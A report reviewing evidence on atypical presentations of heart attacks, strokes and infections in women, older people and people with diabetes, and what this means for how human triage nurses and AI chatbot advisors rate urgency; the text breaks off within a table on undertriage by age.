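# Whether AI medical advisors miss atypical presentations of serious conditions in the patients whom human triage misses

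## What triage is and what makes a presentation atypical

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, telephone services do it for callers, and many people at home now ask an artificial intelligence (AI) program to do it. Triage is easiest when a patient's symptoms match the standard description of a disease. The symptoms of heart attacks, strokes and serious infections do not always match, and for heart attacks the mismatch is more common in women, older people and people with diabetes.

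*Pregabalin and atypical NSTEMI presentation in a diabetic woman (masked myocardial ischemia)* (Donkor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who came to a hospital in Griffin, Georgia, on 27 September 2025 with sudden nausea, vomiting and weakness, but no chest pain. Three blood tests in a row showed a rising level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. But her electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) showed nothing specific, a scan of her abdomen was clear, and her stomach symptoms were easing. Her doctors concluded that her heart was probably not the cause, but they gave her heart drugs before sending her home. Within 24 hours she was back, still vomiting, with a dull pain around the navel. A new ECG showed changes across most of the heart. X-rays of her coronary arteries, which supply the heart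 muscle, showed that one was completely blocked and two others were seriously narrowed. She had bypass surgery, and four weeks later she was well enough to start rehabilitation.

Donkor and colleagues attribute the lack of chest pain mainly to nerve damage from diabetes, which can dull pain from the internal organs. They suspect that pregabalin, a nerve-pain drug the patient was taking, dulled it further, though a single case can't confirm this. Her doctors had troponin results and an ECG and still leaned towards a stomach problem. Someone who types the same complaint into a chatbot reports only nausea, vomiting and weakness, with no test results.

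### How nurses sort patients, and how the sorting goes wrong

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). The nurse answers four questions in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now. Patients who do, such as those who are unresponsive or in severe respiratory distress, get level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient gets level 2. This level includes patients with signs of a stroke and those with chest pain that might be acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in blood flow to the heart that can be either a heart attack (myocardial infarction) or unstable angina.

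For the remaining patients only, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the visit will use. Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Two different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. The nurse checks vital signs last. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level.

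For a patient like the woman in Georgia, the triage level depends almost entirely on the second question. A nurse who suspects a heart problem assigns level 2, while one who suspects a stomach upset goes on to count the blood tests, intravenous fluids and scan she will need, and assigns level 3. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that cardiac events can show as fatigue, nausea, vomiting or weakness, but the algorithm takes this into account only if the nurse already suspects a cardiac event. The check on vital signs does not reliably catch a missed case, because older patients may not have the usual response to illness and common drugs can keep the readings normal. Beta blockers hold down the heart rate, and corticosteroids blunt the immune response.

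Undertriage is assigning a patient less urgency than the condition warrants, and overtriage is assigning more. Both definitions need a standard for what the condition warranted, which is hard to establish. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, judged each triage level by what later happened to the patient in the emergency department. They counted a level 3 as undertriage if the patient went on to need a critical intervention, such as a ventilator or a transfer to intensive care. They counted a level 2 or 3 as overtriage if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resources.

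The method is objective and works on millions of records, but it can miss triage errors when the hospital also misses the diagnosis. If the hospital sends home a level 3 patient with an unrecognised heart attack, she may receive no critical intervention, and the method then counts her triage level as correct. Such patients are quite likely to lack textbook signs.

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a nurse or machine classifies as emergencies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypothetical patients warrant level 1 or 2, and nurses assign one of those levels to 80 of them. Sensitivity is 80%, and the other 20, who were given a lower level, are undertriaged. If the nurses also assign level 2 to 90 of the other 900 patients, those 90 are overtriaged, or 10% of the non-emergencies.

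The undertriage rate depends greatly on the denominator. The 20 undertriaged patients are 20% of the emergencies but only 2% of all arrivals, and published figures use both. This largely explains why Sax and colleagues found undertriage in 3.3% of visits but, in the same data, a sensitivity of only 66% for patients who needed critical care.

High sensitivity is also easy to achieve by overtriaging. An advisor that told all 1,000 patients to come in immediately would have 100% sensitivity but would overtriage 900 of them. Sax and colleagues caution that efforts to reduce undertriage may increase overtriage, and vice versa, so a sensitivity figure means little without the overtriage figure.

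### Atypical compared with what

An atypical presentation is a case of a disease, in any patient, that lacks the features textbooks list for it. *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial Infarction* reviews 56 patients from published case reports, 36 of them men. Twelve patients had stomach or bowel discomfort, ten had chest pain without the usual character of heart pain, seven had fainted, and a few had earache or hiccups. Doctors tend to publish cases because they are odd, so the review can't be used to estimate how often these presentations occur or who is most likely to have them, but it does show that they are not limited to women.

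Whether a symptom is considered typical depends on whose cases went into the description. A textbook list of symptoms is based on the patients doctors had seen and written about at the time. If few of those patients were women, or very old, the textbook will list symptoms that are common in 80-year-old women as atypical.

The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint statement of four cardiology bodies, discourages the terms "typical" and "atypical" (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026). Mills and colleagues cite research in which symptoms labelled "atypical" were more common among women, and they think the label may contribute to late diagnosis. But they also note that chest pain is the most common symptom in both sexes, and that most women, older people and people with diabetes who have a heart attack report chest pain or discomfort.

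The objection is fair, but much of the research on triage still uses the term, and the mismatch between a case and a list needs some name. The mismatch can also be a matter of degree. Mills and colleagues report that symptom severity is not associated with a diagnosis of heart attack. Under the ESI, however, a pain score of 7 or more out of 10 is a reason to consider level 2. A patient with mild chest pressure has a symptom on the list but may still not look urgent.

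A case can also be atypical in one kind of evidence and typical in another. *Atypical Presentation of Acute Myocardial Infarction As Syncope and Abdominal Pain* (Ja'anini and Al-Ma'ai'a, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with diabetes who had fainted and had severe abdominal pain but no chest pain. His ECG showed a recognised heart attack pattern, and his doctors sent him for emergency treatment of a blocked coronary artery. The case would have been much harder to diagnose from symptoms alone, which is what an AI program working from a typed description always has to do.

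### Where AI advisors come in

In this report, an AI advisor is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) that tells a patient or clinician what may be wrong and how urgently to act. For many people, the advisor is a general chatbot. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for health. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over.

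In a survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But Gallup found that 14% of recent users, a projected total of about 14 million US adults, had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. These people may get no triage other than the AI's.

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask the user a series of questions and return possible causes, usually with a level of urgency. The older ones run on hand-written rules, and some newer ones use a language model. In emergency departments, AI can serve as decision support, suggesting a triage level that the nurse accepts or overrules. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* that hospitals have begun to deploy AI for this purpose. They tested language models on the information a triage nurse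 would have: vital signs, a pain score and the patient's main complaint in free text. Consumer chatbots normally tell people to stay at home, see a doctor within some days or go to an emergency department now, rather than giving an ESI level, so undertriage by a chatbot means recommending a slower option than the condition warrants.

Researchers often test these advisors with vignettes, which are short written patient cases. The Emergency Nurses Association uses similar cases to teach the ESI. One, rated level 3, is a 45-year-old with normal vital signs whose lower left leg became painful and swollen two days ago, after a 12-hour car trip. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, for which a team in New York prepared 60 vignettes. Three physicians set the correct urgency level for each, and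 the team ran every case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race or gender, or whether someone played down the symptoms.

### Two failures that look alike

A design like that can reveal two faults. One is the effect of the stated group, where the advice changes when only the patient's stated sex, age or other attribute changes. Researchers look for it with counterfactual pairs, two copies of one case that differ in a single attribute. Lee and colleagues made twelve copies of each emergency record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. They kept the clinical details the same, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the stated sex or race.

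The other fault, the effect of the presentation, is worse advice for cases without textbook signs, whoever the patient is. Counterfactual pairs cannot reveal it because both copies have the same symptoms. Researchers have to compare different cases, such as heart attacks with and without chest pain. Mount Sinai's account contains a hint of this fault, since the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and worse where the danger was less obvious.

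An AI model can easily miss a condition because the symptoms are atypical, regardless of who the patient is. An advisor that has seen thousands of descriptions of heart attacks with crushing chest pain and very few with vomiting will tend to treat vomiting as a stomach complaint, whether the patient is a man or a woman. Women as a group could still fare worse if they have the atypical symptoms more often.

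Suppose the advisor catches 95% of emergencies with textbook signs and 50% of those without, in both men and women. If 20 of every 100 men with an emergency lack the signs, it catches 86 of the 100. If 40 of every 100 women lack them, it catches 77. That is a gap of nine patients per 100, but counterfactual pairs would show no difference because the advisor is equally accurate for men and women with the same signs.

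The reverse is just as possible. An advisor might link nausea and weakness to the heart as reliably as it does chest pain, yet rate both as less urgent whenever the word "woman" appears. Its advice would then depend on that word, not on how typical the symptoms were.

Advice should sometimes change with the patient's stated group. The Emergency Nurses Association assigns level 4 to a healthy 29-year-old with painful urination, but level 2 to an elderly patient with symptoms of a urinary infection, because the infection may have turned into urosepsis, a life-threatening reaction to it. Age is evidence in that case, and an advisor that ignored it would give worse advice. The two effects can also work in opposite directions. An advisor that underrates vomiting in general might still send a woman with diabetes to hospital because the word "diabetes" raised its estimate of the danger. Leaving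 her diabetes out of the description for the sake of equal treatment would remove the detail that led to the right advice.

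## How emergencies present in women, older people and people with diabetes

The largest counts of missing textbook signs concern heart attacks, and most of them ask about a single sign, chest pain.

### Women

Canto, Rogers and colleagues, in *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation* (2012), analysed 1,143,513 patients in the US National Registry of Myocardial Infarction who were admitted to hospital with a confirmed heart attack between 1994 and 2006. Of these, 42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men arrived without chest pain. The definition of chest pain was broad enough to include discomfort, pressure or tightness in the chest and pain in the arm, neck or jaw, according to I.M. Matters' *Different MI presentations between the sexes diminish with age, observational study finds* (2012). The data included no other symptoms, as Healio's *Younger women more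 likely than men to experience MI without chest pain* (2012) notes, so the registry can't show what patients without chest pain felt instead.

The women were also much older than the men, with a mean age of 73.9 against 66.5. Canto and colleagues therefore compared the sexes within age bands and adjusted for other differences. They reported odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that women lacked chest pain more often than men. The ratio was 1.30 under the age of 45, 1.24 between 55 and 64, and only 1.03 at 75 and over. If 40 of every 100 men aged 75 and over lack chest pain, a ratio of 1.03 means that about 41 of every 100 women do. The raw percentages for all ages, 42% of women and 31% of men, give a ratio of 1.63, which is higher than in any age band. Much of the gap must therefore come from the women's greater age and the other differences the researchers adjusted for.

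The gap between women and men in how often they lack chest pain is widest among the young, but older women lack it more often than younger women. UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of teaching notes on emergency medicine, reports that almost a fifth of women under 45 had no chest pain, less than half the share among women of all ages. Among patients without chest pain, women's odds of dying in hospital were 1.18 times men's in those under 45 and 0.81 times men's in those 75 and over.

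A study in Edinburgh reached a very different result. *Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction* (Ferry, Anand and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,941 emergency patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome from the larger High-STEACS trial. A research nurse asked each patient about symptoms before diagnosis and without knowing the troponin result. Two doctors later decided independently who had had a heart attack. In the usual kind, called type 1, a diseased coronary artery becomes blocked or narrowed. Among patients with this kind, 84 of 90 women and 171 of 184 men had reported chest pain, or 93% of each.

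Among patients with a heart attack, typical pain was also more common in women (77%) than in men (59%). Ferry and colleagues called pain typical if it was in the chest, arm or jaw and the patient described it in words such as heavy, tight or crushing. Among all patients in the study, more women than men reported nausea (34% against 22%) and pain spreading to the back (31% against 17%), but mostly in addition to chest pain. Ferry and colleagues suspect that these extra symptoms make the diagnosis less clear to doctors and led to the idea that women's heart attacks are atypical.

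They also tested whether earlier research had left out women with unusual symptoms because older blood tests missed their heart attacks. A more sensitive troponin test, with a lower threshold for women than for men, identified 27 women whom the older test would have missed. Twenty of the 27 had typical pain, about the same share as among the other women.

### Why the two studies disagree

In the US registry, 58% of women had chest pain, compared with 93% in Edinburgh, a difference too large to be due to chance. The Edinburgh study included only 90 women, but the true share among patients like them probably lies between 86% and 97%. The two teams studied different people and learned of their symptoms in different ways.

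Ferry and colleagues enrolled patients only after a doctor had ordered a troponin test for suspected acute coronary syndrome. Chest pain is the main reason to suspect it, and more than nine in ten of those enrolled had it, whether or not their heart turned out to be the cause. A woman with only nausea and weakness could enter the study only if a doctor already suspected her heart. The study also excluded people who could not give consent, which would rule out many who were confused or very ill.

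Ferry and colleagues reply that emergency doctors order troponin so freely that the study included a broad range of patients. They add that registries are selective too, since they contain only diagnosed heart attacks. That is true, but undiagnosed heart attacks are likely to be the ones without chest pain. Leaving them out probably makes the registry's 58% too high, so the true gap between it and the Edinburgh figure may be even larger.

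The Edinburgh team also excluded patients with ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a type of heart attack with a distinctive ECG pattern, because ambulances took them straight to treatment, bypassing the emergency department. This exclusion matters less, since most younger patients of both sexes had classic chest pain (88.3% of women and 92.4% of men) in a pooled analysis cited by *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*.

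The other difference is who wrote the symptoms down. A patient may mention a tightness in the chest, and a busy doctor may record "no chest pain". The registry's definition would have counted the tightness, but only if the hospital's notes had mentioned it. Ferry and colleagues cite a study of consultations in which doctors reworked patients' accounts until they fitted the diagnostic criteria. Notes can also omit symptoms entirely. *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* describes a search of 5,358 discharge summaries from a hospital in Pakistan. The researchers detected no heart attack symptoms in 2,019 of them, in some cases because the patient had come from another hospital or was critically ill on arrival. Among the summaries with symptoms, 56% of women's and 69% of men's mentioned chest pain, almost exactly the US percentages.

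A German registry helps separate the two explanations because, like the US registry, it started from confirmed heart attacks, but its nurses also interviewed the patients. Schmitz, Wein and colleagues (2024), in *Do patients with diabetes with new onset acute myocardial infarction present ...*, used the records of 5,900 people in and around Augsburg who had a first heart attack between 2010 and 2017. The paper focuses on diabetes but also gives figures by sex, which together show chest pain, pressure or tightness in 76% of women and 78% of men.

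| Source | Patients | Where the symptoms came from | Women with chest pain | Men with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canto and colleagues | Confirmed heart attacks, US | Hospital data | 58% | 69% |
| *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* | Confirmed heart attacks, Pakistan | Discharge summaries | 56% | 69% |
| Schmitz and colleagues | First heart attacks at ages 25 to 84, Germany | Interview some days later | 76% | 78% |
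| Ferry and colleagues | Suspected acute coronary syndrome, later confirmed as type 1 heart attack, Scotland | Interview before diagnosis | 93% | 93% |

The sex gap nearly disappears in both interview studies, which suggests that note-taking produces part of it. But almost a quarter of the Augsburg patients still had no chest pain, compared with 7% in Edinburgh, most likely because the Edinburgh study included only patients whom a doctor already suspected of having a heart attack. The Augsburg figure may be inaccurate because patients had several days to forget a symptom or to learn which symptoms a heart attack is supposed to have. The registry also excluded patients over 84 and those who died within 24 hours of admission. Its figure is still a better guide than Edinburgh's to patients whom nobody has yet suspected of having a heart attack.

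### The pooled evidence, and the word "atypical"

van Oosterhout, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Symptom Presentation in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, combined 27 studies of patients with a confirmed diagnosis, more than 1.2 million people in all. Chest pain was the most common symptom in both sexes, at 74% in women and 79% in men. Women had about twice the odds of pain between the shoulder blades (odds ratio 2.15) and higher odds of nausea or vomiting (1.64) and shortness of breath (1.34). They had lower odds of chest pain (0.70) and of sweating (0.84).

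The difference in chest pain remained after adjustment. *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* reproduces the team's adjusted odds ratio for chest pain, 0.67, which is slightly further from 1 than the unadjusted ratio. So there is probably a real difference, but it is modest. Van Oosterhout and colleagues thought it might arise because women more often have type 2 heart attacks, in which a problem such as a very fast heartbeat or anaemia leaves the heart short of oxygen. *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients* tested this by studying only patients with type 1 heart attacks and no STEMI pattern on the ECG. Women still lacked chest discomfort more often than men, but being female was the weakest independent predictor of its absence.

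The symptoms people describe by telephone are closer to what a patient might type into a chatbot. *Gender stratified analyses of symptoms*, a study of telephone triage in the Netherlands, found more similarities than differences between the sexes in the symptoms associated with acute coronary syndrome. The main exceptions were how severe women's pain was and whether it spread.

Evidence of this kind led van Oosterhout and colleagues to conclude that doctors should stop calling symptoms typical or atypical. The US *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) took a similar position a year later, for the more practical reason that "atypical" does not help to find the cause of the pain and that people can take it to mean harmless. It recommends that doctors call chest pain cardiac, possibly cardiac or noncardiac. It also broadens the idea of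 chest pain, so that pain or pressure in the shoulders, arms, neck, back, upper abdomen or jaw should raise the same suspicion, as should shortness of breath and fatigue.

The wider definition also produces false alarms, because many people who are tired or short of breath have nothing wrong with their hearts. Even the textbook features do little to show who is having a heart attack. In Edinburgh, about 12% of the women with suspected acute coronary syndrome had a type 1 heart attack. Having three or more typical features raised that probability only to about 14%, and in men the features had no clear predictive value. Typical symptoms are common in people with heart attacks, but they are nearly as common in people whose suspected heart attack is ruled out.

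Public campaigns teach people to recognise a stroke by a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. Most women and men with a stroke have at least one of these signs, but women are somewhat more likely to have vaguer symptoms such as confusion, headache or weakness all over. Age complicates this comparison, since women tend to be older when they have a stroke, and so does the stroke's position. A stroke at the back of the brain can cause dizziness, vomiting and unsteadiness without any weakness in the face or arm, in either sex.

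### People with diabetes

Of the 5,900 patients in Augsburg, 1,859 had diabetes. Schmitz and colleagues found that 71.4% of the patients with diabetes had chest pain, compared with 79.7% of those without. The patients with diabetes were also less likely to report sweating, dizziness, or pain in the arms, shoulders and jaw. Shortness of breath was the only symptom that was clearly more common among them (55% compared with 48%).

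Nausea and vomiting were less common in patients with diabetes than in those without (27% against 31%), so diabetes does not tend to add vomiting, which the woman in Georgia had. In Augsburg, patients with diabetes mostly differed in having fewer symptoms. A heart attack with few symptoms is hard to recognise because the patient may have little to report beyond being out of breath, which is a different problem from having misleading symptoms.

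The difference in chest pain between heart attack patients with and without diabetes shrank when Schmitz and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The unadjusted odds ratio for chest pain with diabetes was 0.63. Adjusting for age and sex raised it to 0.71. It rose to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96) after further adjustment for the type of heart attack, kidney function, the heart's pumping strength, the delay before reaching hospital and a blood marker of heart damage. Kidney function and pumping strength made the most difference.

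The adjusted ratio is the natural figure for judging whether diabetes itself dulls the pain of a heart attack, although it may understate the effect. Diabetes damages the kidneys, so adjusting for kidney function may remove part of the effect of diabetes along with the effects of other illnesses. The unadjusted 71% is the right figure for a triage nurse, who needs to know how often patients with diabetes mention chest pain when they are having a heart attack.

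The difference also depended on age. Among patients under 55, Schmitz and colleagues found no significant association between diabetes and any of the 12 symptoms they asked about, and the odds ratio for chest pain was 1.19, in the opposite direction. The odds ratio for chest pain was 0.76 among patients aged 65 to 74 and 0.87 among those aged 75 to 84, though the latter could be due to chance. Each age group is much smaller than the whole sample, so it's unclear exactly at what age the effect begins or whether it fades in the very old.

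*Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients* also found that diabetes independently predicted an absence of chest discomfort. But Schmitz and colleagues cite a registry study of 4,028 people in northern Sweden that found no difference in typical symptoms between patients with and without diabetes. They suggest that newer troponin tests may explain the conflicting results, because the tests detect smaller heart attacks, which more often have unusual symptoms. The Swedish patients had their heart attacks between 2000 and 2006, before such tests were in wide use.

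It is clearer that heart attack patients without typical chest pain die more often. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Impact of Atypical Chest Pain and Diabetes Mellitus*, followed 11,159 heart attack patients from 20 large Korean hospitals for two years. Doctors classed the pain as atypical in 17% of patients with diabetes and 11% of those without. Among patients with diabetes, 29.5% of those with atypical pain died within two years, compared with 11.4% of those with typical pain. Among patients without diabetes, the figures were 20.4% and 6.3%. Patients with both diabetes and atypical pain died most often, but the relative increase in deaths associated with atypical pain was larger in patients without diabetes.

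Delays in recognising and treating the heart attack are unlikely to fully explain why these patients died. They reached hospital later and waited longer for treatment once there, but they were also older and had more kidney disease, more previous heart attacks and more signs of heart failure. Lee, Moon and colleagues adjusted for both delays and most of these other differences, and patients with diabetes and atypical pain still had more than twice the risk of death of the comparison group. Atypical pain may partly be a marker of a sicker patient, in which case faster triage would save some of these people but would not eliminate their excess risk.

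### Does nerve damage explain the missing pain?

Nerve damage is the usual explanation for painless heart attacks in people with diabetes, and the one Donkor and colleagues gave in the Georgia case. Years of high blood sugar injure small nerve fibres, so when the heart runs short of oxygen, the pain signal reaches the brain weakly or not at all. Schmitz and colleagues report that up to half of all people with diabetes develop peripheral nerve damage, and that it becomes more common the longer they have had the disease.

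The age pattern in Augsburg fits this. Damage that takes years or decades to develop should be rare in patients under 55, and diabetes made no difference in that group. But older patients with diabetes differ from younger ones in many other ways. Kidney function, which was important in the Augsburg results, is at least one possible rival explanation. Schmitz and colleagues cite Korean research that found poor kidney function to be a major risk factor for painless heart attacks, particularly in combination with diabetes.

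Neither the Augsburg team nor Lee, Moon and colleagues measured nerve damage in their patients. In the Augsburg records, the median time since diagnosis was seven years, and a quarter of the patients had known of their diabetes for a year or less. That seems short for nerve damage, which takes decades to develop, although type 2 diabetes can go undiagnosed for years. A direct test would measure nerve function in heart attack patients with diabetes and check whether those with damaged nerves are the ones without pain. Nerve damage is a plausible mechanism that fits the pattern, but the two registries don't establish it as the cause.

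### Older people

Much of the evidence on age comes from the heart attack studies. In the US registry, almost a fifth of women under 45 lacked chest pain, compared with 42% of women of all ages, most of whom were far older. In Korea, patients with atypical pain were older than those with typical pain, by about three years among patients with diabetes and six years among those without.

In a Swedish registry cited by Lee, Moon and colleagues, 57.7% of heart attack patients aged 65 and over without chest pain died within five years, compared with 34% of those with it. Among patients under 65, the figures were 25.5% and 7.9%. Only 19% of the patients without chest pain had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 40% of all patients in the registry. Doctors may have judged some of them too frail to benefit, so failure to recognise heart attacks may not explain the whole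 gap in treatment.

Gulati and colleagues advise doctors to consider acute coronary syndrome in patients over 75 with chest pain who also have shortness of breath, fainting or sudden confusion, or who have had an unexplained fall. They rate the evidence for this as limited. The advice does not cover an 85-year-old whose family brings her in after a fall and who mentions no pain, although a nurse would need such a rule for a patient like her.

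Infections can be missed in a similar way. The fever response to infection often weakens with age, and many frail older people also have a lower normal temperature. If someone's temperature is usually 36.2°C, it can rise by 1.5°C and still be below 38°C, the level at which many people would call it a fever. An older person with pneumonia or a serious urinary infection may have a normal-looking temperature and complain only of weakness or a poor appetite. Drugs that lower temperature, such as paracetamol, can make the infection even harder to detect.

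In older people with an abdominal emergency, the abdomen often doesn't react to touch as expected. When an appendix bursts or an ulcer makes a hole in the stomach wall, the lining of the abdomen becomes inflamed. In younger adults, the muscles over it usually tighten and hurt when a doctor presses on them. Older people may have thinner muscles and feel less pain, so the abdomen can stay soft even when the condition is life-threatening. They may complain only of vague discomfort or constipation, symptoms with many harmless causes.

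Sudden confusion (delirium) and falls are even less specific. Either can be the first and only obvious sign of an infection, a heart attack, a stroke, internal bleeding or a drug reaction. An ageing brain has less reserve capacity, so an illness elsewhere in the body can disturb attention and balance before it causes symptoms in the affected organ. After a fall, a bruised hip may seem to explain everything, so nobody asks why the patient fell. If she already has dementia, her family may attribute the new confusion to it, although delirium develops over hours or days and dementia usually over months or years.

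Confused older patients are the hardest to count, partly because they can't reliably say whether their chest hurts. The Edinburgh study required consent, and the Augsburg registry required an interview and excluded anyone over 84, so both would have missed many of the oldest and most confused patients. Hospital records include these patients, but a record that doesn't mention chest pain may mean only that the patient couldn't describe it.

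### How far age explains the other two patterns

The claim about older people has the best support of the three. It covers the widest range of conditions, and in the heart attack data it holds in women and in people with and without diabetes. Some older patients who seem to have no pain probably feel it but can't report it. This makes little difference to triage, because a nurse can't act on a symptom that nobody mentions.

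Women are more likely than men to lack chest pain during a heart attack, but the difference is smaller than often claimed. In the US registry, after Canto and colleagues adjusted for other differences, women and men aged 75 and over were almost equally likely to lack chest pain. Younger women were modestly more likely to lack it than men of similar age, so age can't explain the remaining difference. That difference was largest in young women, in whom heart attacks without chest pain are least common.

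The diabetes claim lies somewhere between the other two. Age and sex together explain only about a quarter of the difference in Augsburg, and kidney disease and a weak heart explain much of the rest. But patients under 55 showed no sign of the effect, so age seems to matter mainly because it reflects how long people have had diabetes and the illnesses that accompany it. On this evidence, a 40-year-old having a heart attack is about as likely to feel chest pain with diabetes as without it.

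## How often human triage underrates these patients, and why

A lack of textbook signs matters at triage only if it leads nurses and doctors to underrate the patient. The simplest check is to compare how urgent staff judged patients who had the same emergency with and without the usual symptoms.

### When the usual signs are missing

Al-Rumhi, Al Sabei and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Organisational-Level Factors on Delayed Door-to-Balloon Time*, studied 426 cases of STEMI, the type of heart attack with a distinctive ECG pattern, at two hospitals in Muscat, Oman. All the patients had an emergency procedure to reopen a blocked artery. The researchers called a case atypical if the complaint at triage resembled indigestion. Nurses put 192 of the 426 patients in the three least urgent levels of a five-level scale.

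Of the 192 patients whom nurses underrated, 77 had atypical symptoms. About 124 of all 426 patients had atypical symptoms, so nurses underrated roughly 62% of the atypical cases and even 38% of those with textbook symptoms. Every patient had the same type of heart attack, so all 192 ratings were too low, even where a nurse relied on the fact that indigestion is usually harmless.

Al-Rumhi and colleagues also report that atypical symptoms tripled the odds of waiting more than 90 minutes for the procedure. Because about 84% of all the patients waited that long, tripling the odds might raise the rate only from 80% to 92%. The longest stage, with a median of 78 minutes, was between the ECG and arrival in the procedure room, so the triage level can explain only part of the wait.

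Doctors can still catch an emergency that a nurse has underrated. Pope and colleagues (2000), in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*, used data from a trial of 10,689 patients who came to ten US hospitals with chest pain or other symptoms of a possible heart problem. Doctors mistakenly sent home 19 of the 889 patients with heart attacks (2.1%) and 22 of the 966 with unstable angina (2.3%). McCarthy, Beshansky and colleagues had earlier found a similar rate, 1.9%, for heart attacks. In a hospital, then, an underrated patient more often faces a delay than a missed diagnosis, whereas someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice has no doctor there to catch the mistake.

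The patients whom doctors sent home tended to lack the usual evidence. The odds of a mistaken discharge were 2.7 times as high when shortness of breath was the main complaint, and 3.3 times as high when the ECG was normal or inconclusive. Pope and colleagues conclude that these discharges are associated with more deaths. For heart attacks, they estimate 1.9 times the risk of death, but the number of patients was so small that the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.2, which includes no difference.

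For strokes, the usual signs make an even larger difference. Doctors rarely miss a stroke that paralyses one side of the body. In one comparison, they misdiagnosed 4% of strokes with traditional symptoms and 64% of those without. Hospital records from nine US states cover about 187,000 people admitted in 2009 with strokes or brief, stroke-like attacks. Of these people, 1.2% had left an emergency department in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis of harmless headache or dizziness.

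Counting every earlier visit with a non-stroke diagnosis raises the figure to 12.7%, but some of those visits, such as ones for a sprain, were unrelated to the stroke. Visits for headache and dizziness were bunched in the last few days before admission, while those for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. This suggests many of the headaches and dizzy spells were early signs of the stroke. But the records contain billing codes rather than doctors' notes, so nobody could check individual cases.

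*Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke in the Emergency Department* (2016) found that emergency departments around Cincinnati missed one in seven ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery. They missed strokes more often in patients with reduced consciousness, and most commonly labelled the missed cases "altered mental status". Only 1.1% of the missed patients would have qualified for the standard clot-dissolving drug, so recognising the others' strokes would have changed their immediate treatment less than the miss rate suggests.

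### Women

Pope and colleagues found that, for heart attacks and unstable angina combined, the odds of a mistaken discharge were 6.7 times as high for women under 55 as for other patients (confidence interval 1.4 to 32.5). If doctors mistakenly sent home 2% of comparable patients, an odds ratio of 6.7 would mean they sent home about 12% of the younger women, but the interval allows anything from 3% to 40%. The analysis included only 41 missed patients, men and women together. For heart attacks alone, Pope and colleagues report race and the ECG as predictors, but not sex. The finding is a good reason to suspect a problem, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how large it is.

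The stroke records show a smaller and much more certain difference. Women's odds of a missed stroke were about a third higher than men's.

In triage data that cover all conditions, however, women are undertriaged less often than men. Sax and colleagues analysed 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California and found that women's risk of undertriage was 19% lower than men's. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) compared nurses' ratings with the levels doctors assigned at the end of 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Among patients whom nurses had put at level 3, women had 19% lower odds than men of belonging at level 1 or 2. Nurses also overtriaged women more often than men.

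These figures don't rule out a problem with women's emergencies, because they count errors per visit or per triage level, not per emergency. Suppose 1,000 men visit, 50 of them with an emergency, and nurses miss 10 of those emergencies. Suppose 1,000 women also visit, 30 of them with an emergency, and nurses miss 9. Undertriage is slightly rarer per visit among the women, but nurses missed 30% of their emergencies, compared with 20% of the men's. Sax and colleagues partly corrected for this by adjusting for vital signs and other illnesses, but they did not adjust for the main complaint.

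The two results are therefore compatible. Nurses do not seem to underrate women in general, but doctors seem to miss some heart problems and strokes more often in women than in men. *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which women with acute coronary syndrome received less urgent triage levels than men. Its own analysis of triage records from Bordeaux points to a small disadvantage for women across all conditions.

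### Older people

Whether nurses underrate older people depends on how undertriage is measured. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) compared patients aged 80 and over with those aged 18 to 64, using data from 418,025 adult visits to a Boston hospital. It counted patients as critically ill if they died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours. The data give three different results for undertriage. The last row of the table is calculated from Nguyen's counts.

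| What the figure counts | Aged 80 and over | Aged 18 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critically ill patients whom nurses put at levels 3 to 5 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
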